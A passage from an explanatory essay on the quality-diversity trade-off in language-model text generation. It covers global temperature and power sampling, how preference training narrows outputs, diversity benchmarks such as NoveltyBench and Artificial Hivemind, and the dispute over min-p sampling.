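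Second, they used one cutoff for every prompt. For some prompts almost no samples were above it, but for others it removed nearly half the samples and left the worse ones. (The preprint reports that less than 0.5 percent were discarded, which evidently cannot be true for every prompt.) They left prompt-specific cutoffs for future work. The experiment is therefore a fair test of selective sampling as they built it, but a weaker test of global temperature in general.

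### What changed in the 2021 version

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) is a shorter version of the 2020 paper, presented at a workshop on human evaluation in April. It drops selective sampling, the formula for G and the figure of −58.09, but keeps the comparison at equal entropy, the likelihood trap and the argument against copying human mistakes. It now lists 15 configurations but still reports nearly 10,000 samples. Fifteen configurations would give 7,200, so the total probably still includes selective sampling.

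The new version adds a check on entropy as a measure of diversity. Across sentences from GPT-2, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.80 with distinct-1 and 0.77 with distinct-2, which count different words and word pairs. Higher entropy therefore goes with a wider vocabulary, but the extra variety may not be useful, because random words would also raise all three measures.

### Whole-sequence sampling for reasoning

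Global temperature has since had more success on mathematics and coding problems, where quality means a correct answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised a model's probabilities for whole texts to the fourth power and sampled from the result, which is equivalent to a global temperature of 0.25. They do not cite the 2020 preprint, but they explain the difference from ordinary temperature with a nearly identical two-token example.

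Rejection sampling would be impractical for solutions hundreds of tokens long, so they used a method that revises a draft. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. Each time, it keeps either the old or the new draft, using a rule based on their probabilities. After ten attempts, the model moves on to the next block. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that is 7 to 40 times faster.

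Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested whether the gains really come from sampling this distribution. They found that the existing methods don't reach it with realistic amounts of computing, and instead act as a search for probable text. A much simpler search did almost as well. It writes 16 solutions in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. Both papers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, on MATH500:

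| Method | Karan and Du | Talwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8% | 39.0% |
| Ordinary low temperature | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Approximate global temperature | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Simple search | not tested | 70.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | not tested |

Ordinary low-temperature sampling accounts for more than half of the improvement over plain sampling, and the simple search accounts for nearly all the rest. Favoring probable complete texts therefore helps on reasoning tasks, contrary to the 2020 result for rated prose. But there is little evidence that global temperature itself causes the improvement.

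Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. With a version of Qwen2.5-7B tuned to follow instructions, this scored 78.4 percent on MATH500, the best result of any method they tried. With the original model, the answers became very short, because a text with fewer tokens usually has a higher total probability. This is the form of the likelihood trap that also produces empty translations. It could not happen in the 2020 experiment, because every continuation had 30 tokens.

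In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a study led by a different Zhang, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on three models. It scored 2 to 4 percentage points higher than standard sampling on MATH500 but showed no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Repetition also returned on AIME, where the share of responses that ended in it rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent.

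Sharpening can also hurt when a system generates several solutions and takes a vote. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer by three routes with probability 0.2 each, and a wrong answer by one route with probability 0.3. The correct answer leads by 0.6 to 0.3. After each route's probability is raised to the fourth power, the wrong answer leads by 0.0081 to 0.0048. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found such losses in practice when they sampled eight solutions per problem and weighted them as a fourth power would. The combined answer got worse for seven of nine pairings of model and test. In the worst case, the score fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent.

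Yang and colleagues found that part of the trouble came from using the same power for every problem. For some problems it barely changes the probabilities, while for others it puts almost all the weight on one solution. Selective sampling's single cutoff had a similar fault. They instead weighted each solution by its rank among the samples for the same problem, and stopped rewarding higher probability near the top of the ranking. In the worst case, this brought the score back to 33.1 percent.

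## 2021 to 2026: judging models trained on human preferences

GPT-2 learned only to predict text. Chatbots since then have usually also learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then learned from people's choices between pairs of answers (preference training). Researchers also use such choices to rank finished models, showing people one answer from each of two models and asking which is better.

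### What a preference ranking misses

For a given prompt, a model's win rate against a fixed opponent is an average over its possible answers:

win rate = Σ p_model(y | x) × w(y)

Here w(y) is the chance that people prefer answer y to the opponent's answer. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so no mix of answers can do better than always giving the answer with the highest w. If one joke wins 60 percent of the time and another wins 59 percent, a model that alternates between them wins 59.5 percent of the time, less than if it always told the first. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reveal the lack of variety, because raters never see several answers from one model to the same prompt. HUSE addressed this problem by combining the model's probabilities with the ratings.

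The average also hides disagreement between people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and the raters often disagreed about which answer was better. If 60 percent of users prefer one answer and 40 percent prefer the other, a model that always gives the first will rank highest but never give the minority the answer they prefer.

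### Counting different answers

In *NoveltyBench*, Yiming Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured diversity directly in 20 chat models. Daphne Ippolito, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on decoding, supervised the project, but the paper cites neither of Hugh Zhang's early papers. The researchers wrote 100 of the 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered each prompt ten times, independently and at temperature 1.

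Two answers count as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with new character names is not a new answer. A classifier trained on 1,000 hand-labeled pairs decides whether two answers differ. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with people 79 percent of the time according to the main text, or 71 percent according to the appendix, so the counts are approximate.

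A model could still get a high count by writing ten different bad answers. A second score, utility, gives credit only for new answers and weights them by quality:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p¹⁰) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

The value nᵢ is 1 if the i-th answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. A model trained on human preferences predicts uᵢ, the answer's quality from 1 to 10. The user asks for another answer with probability p = 0.8. Ten different perfect answers would score 10, while the same perfect answer given ten times would score 2.24.

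| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Smaller models gave more varied answers, but how much this improved their utility depended on the model family. The smallest Llama produced twice as many different answers as the largest but had lower utility because so many of them were poor. The smallest Gemma kept its lead over the larger Gemma models after adjusting for quality. All of these models are now old, so the results don't show how late-2026 systems perform.

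For comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its printed answers. But this compares a group of people with one model, and Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that a single person would probably repeat the same answer too. They leave open whether a chatbot should answer like one person or like a group.

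The models could also produce far more variety than their independent samples showed. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the diversity of the eight people. A user who keeps asking can therefore get more varied answers, but someone who asks once will still see the same answer as everybody else.

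### How similar is too similar?

Jiang and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. They turned the answers into embeddings and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and question, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

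Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that this baseline is too easy to beat. Two answers to the same question share a topic, vocabulary and format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. The better comparison is between answers that give different ideas in response to the same question, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-question pairs in one of the original experiments. The answers do repeat ideas, but much less than the first baseline suggested.

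In its best-known example, the Hivemind paper reported that metaphors about time form two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90 percent contained a river and only 3 percent involved weaving. This refutes the claim of two clusters, but it makes the models look more repetitive.

Nobody knows how many people would also choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Running HUSE with crowdworkers today would carry the same risk.

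They also tested whether a better prompt helps. One version told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the study did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

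None of this establishes that preference training is the cause. To establish that, researchers need to test one model at each stage of its training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did so in *Verbalized Sampling*, using a poetry task and Tulu 3, a family of open models. Their diversity score is 100 percent minus the average similarity between answers.

| Stage | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
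| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After preference training | 10.8% |

Each stage removed about half of the remaining diversity, so preference training explains only part of the loss. The base model's higher score is also hard to interpret, because incoherent poems would raise it too.

*The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, attributes some of the loss of diversity to chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards too little diversity. Depending on the model and the data, a model's output can be more varied than the human texts or other target it should match.

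Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a specific cause for the preference stage, typicality bias, which means that raters favor familiar text even when it is no better. They checked which answer raters had found more helpful in 6,874 pairs that the raters had judged equally correct. An answer one standard deviation more probable under a base model had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

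To show how this could narrow a model, they write the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typical text:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x)

Preference training raises the reward but penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, and a weight β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is then

p(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the exponential is constant, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. This has the same effect as the global temperature in the 2020 preprint, with τ = 1/γ. If a base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, γ = 4 changes them to 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

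The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. The estimate of α is 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model, but it comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale becomes only about 0.003 in the formula. If β were 0.1, γ would be 1.03, a slight sharpening. The data support the direction of the bias, but not the claim that it is a main cause of the collapse.

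The finding seems to conflict with the likelihood trap, in which ratings fall for the most probable text. The two are compatible if most chatbot answers are less probable than the point at which ratings start to fall. The analysis fits a single slope, so it could not have detected such a point.

The finding is also relevant to HUSE, which deliberately asks raters how typical a text is. This is harmless when only measuring a finished model. In preference training, however, the model learns to satisfy raters' preference for typical text, and only the penalty β limits the loss of variety.

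Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking the model for five answers with a probability for each. On creative writing, this raised their diversity score by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for the probabilities may not be essential. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes from separate requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from the version with probabilities scored 3.01. For stories, however, the plain list raised the score only from 2.74 to 2.76, while the version with probabilities reached 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers.

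### Min-p sampling and the equal-diversity rule

A dispute over a newer decoding method shows why the 2021 paper's advice to compare methods at equal diversity still matters. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling, which keeps only words whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's. In the earlier example, the most likely word after "The" is "nice", with a probability of 0.5. A fraction of 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.1, so "nice", "dog" and "car" all stay. After "The dog", the most likely word is "has", with a probability of 0.9, so the cutoff is 0.18 and only "has" stays.

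Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, the model Mistral 7B got 18.4 percent right with min-p at temperature 1.5, and 0.7 percent with nucleus sampling. At temperature 0.7, however, it got 35.2 percent with min-p and 36.1 percent with nucleus sampling. Min-p works better at the high temperature, but that is useful only if raising the temperature has some benefit. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing methods at the same temperature on the grounds that users choose a temperature, but different methods can produce different amounts of diversity at the same temperature.

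Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence for min-p and found that the human evaluation had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. They then ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat plain or nucleus sampling on quality or diversity at the settings meant to give varied text. Five were significant on their own, but only one remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

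Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their paper and ran a second human study, which they said reinforced their findings. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch replied that in the new data, min-p led only at settings where it scored lower on quality and diversity than it did at others.

The restored scores from the first study make a rough comparison at equal diversity possible. Raters scored sets of three stories from 1 to 10, and these four settings had nearly the same diversity score:

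| Method | Temperature | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 | 7.66 | 7.96 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 2 | 7.66 | 7.75 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 1 | 7.74 | 8.02 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 3 | 7.66 | 7.57 |

The standard errors on quality are about 0.2, so min-p at temperature 1 has no clear lead over either alternative. The only test that remained significant after the correction compared min-p's quality with that of plain sampling at temperature 3. But in the table, raising min-p's temperature from 1 to 3 did not make the stories more diverse, so there was no reason to use that setting. With only three stories per setting, the evidence is weak for both sides.

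The question is more open for mathematics. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch tested many settings on GSM8K and found that min-p and other methods reached about the same best accuracy when the same number of settings was tried for each. This makes the tuning fair but does not equalize diversity, and the most accurate settings may well produce the least varied answers. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues came closer to the 2021 rule by plotting accuracy against the diversity of correct answers for 20 settings of each method. Min-p had a better trade-off than nucleus sampling, the only other method compared, but the experiment used only Mistral 7B.

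Comparing quality at equal diversity can also show that a method helps. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it word by word. A technique called clamping, which moves each intermediate result to the nearest real words, raised BLEU from 30.8 to 34.2 but made the outputs much more alike. Buzzard then added randomness to the choice of words to restore diversity, and clamping still gave better quality than the baseline at the same diversity.

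### When variety helps find a correct answer

Someone who asks a factual question once benefits little from diverse answers. In medicine or law, a chatbot that gives a different answer each time could do harm. But variety can help a system that makes several attempts and can check them, even when a question has only one correct answer.

Suppose one model always solves 40 percent of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model is better with one attempt. With ten independent attempts and a reliable checker, the first model still solves 40 percent, while the second solves 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Without a checker, the user would have to guess which of the ten answers was right.

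Hugh Zhang's later work applies this idea to programming. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), which he co-wrote, introduced PlanSearch, a method that searches over varied ideas and plans in ordinary language. Zhang says on his home page that this is far more effective than repeated sampling. A plausible reason is that programs sampled repeatedly can differ in details but share the same mistaken approach. That would make varied plans more useful than varied wording, which entropy also measures.

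Variety can also improve training data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each prompting method, then trained small models on worked solutions to them. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8 percent on three mathematics tests. Training with questions from separate requests lowered the average to 30.6 percent, while training with questions from the basic version of verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1 percent.

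Zhang also returned to evaluation to study memorization. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), he and his co-authors built GSM1k, a new test modeled on GSM8K, to find out whether models had seen the original questions in training. Some models showed signs of overfitting to GSM8K, but the leading ones generalized well. The copying model in the HUSE paper similarly looks good until it is tested on text it has not seen. The link between these projects and the early papers is inferred from their subjects, and Zhang does not draw it on his page.
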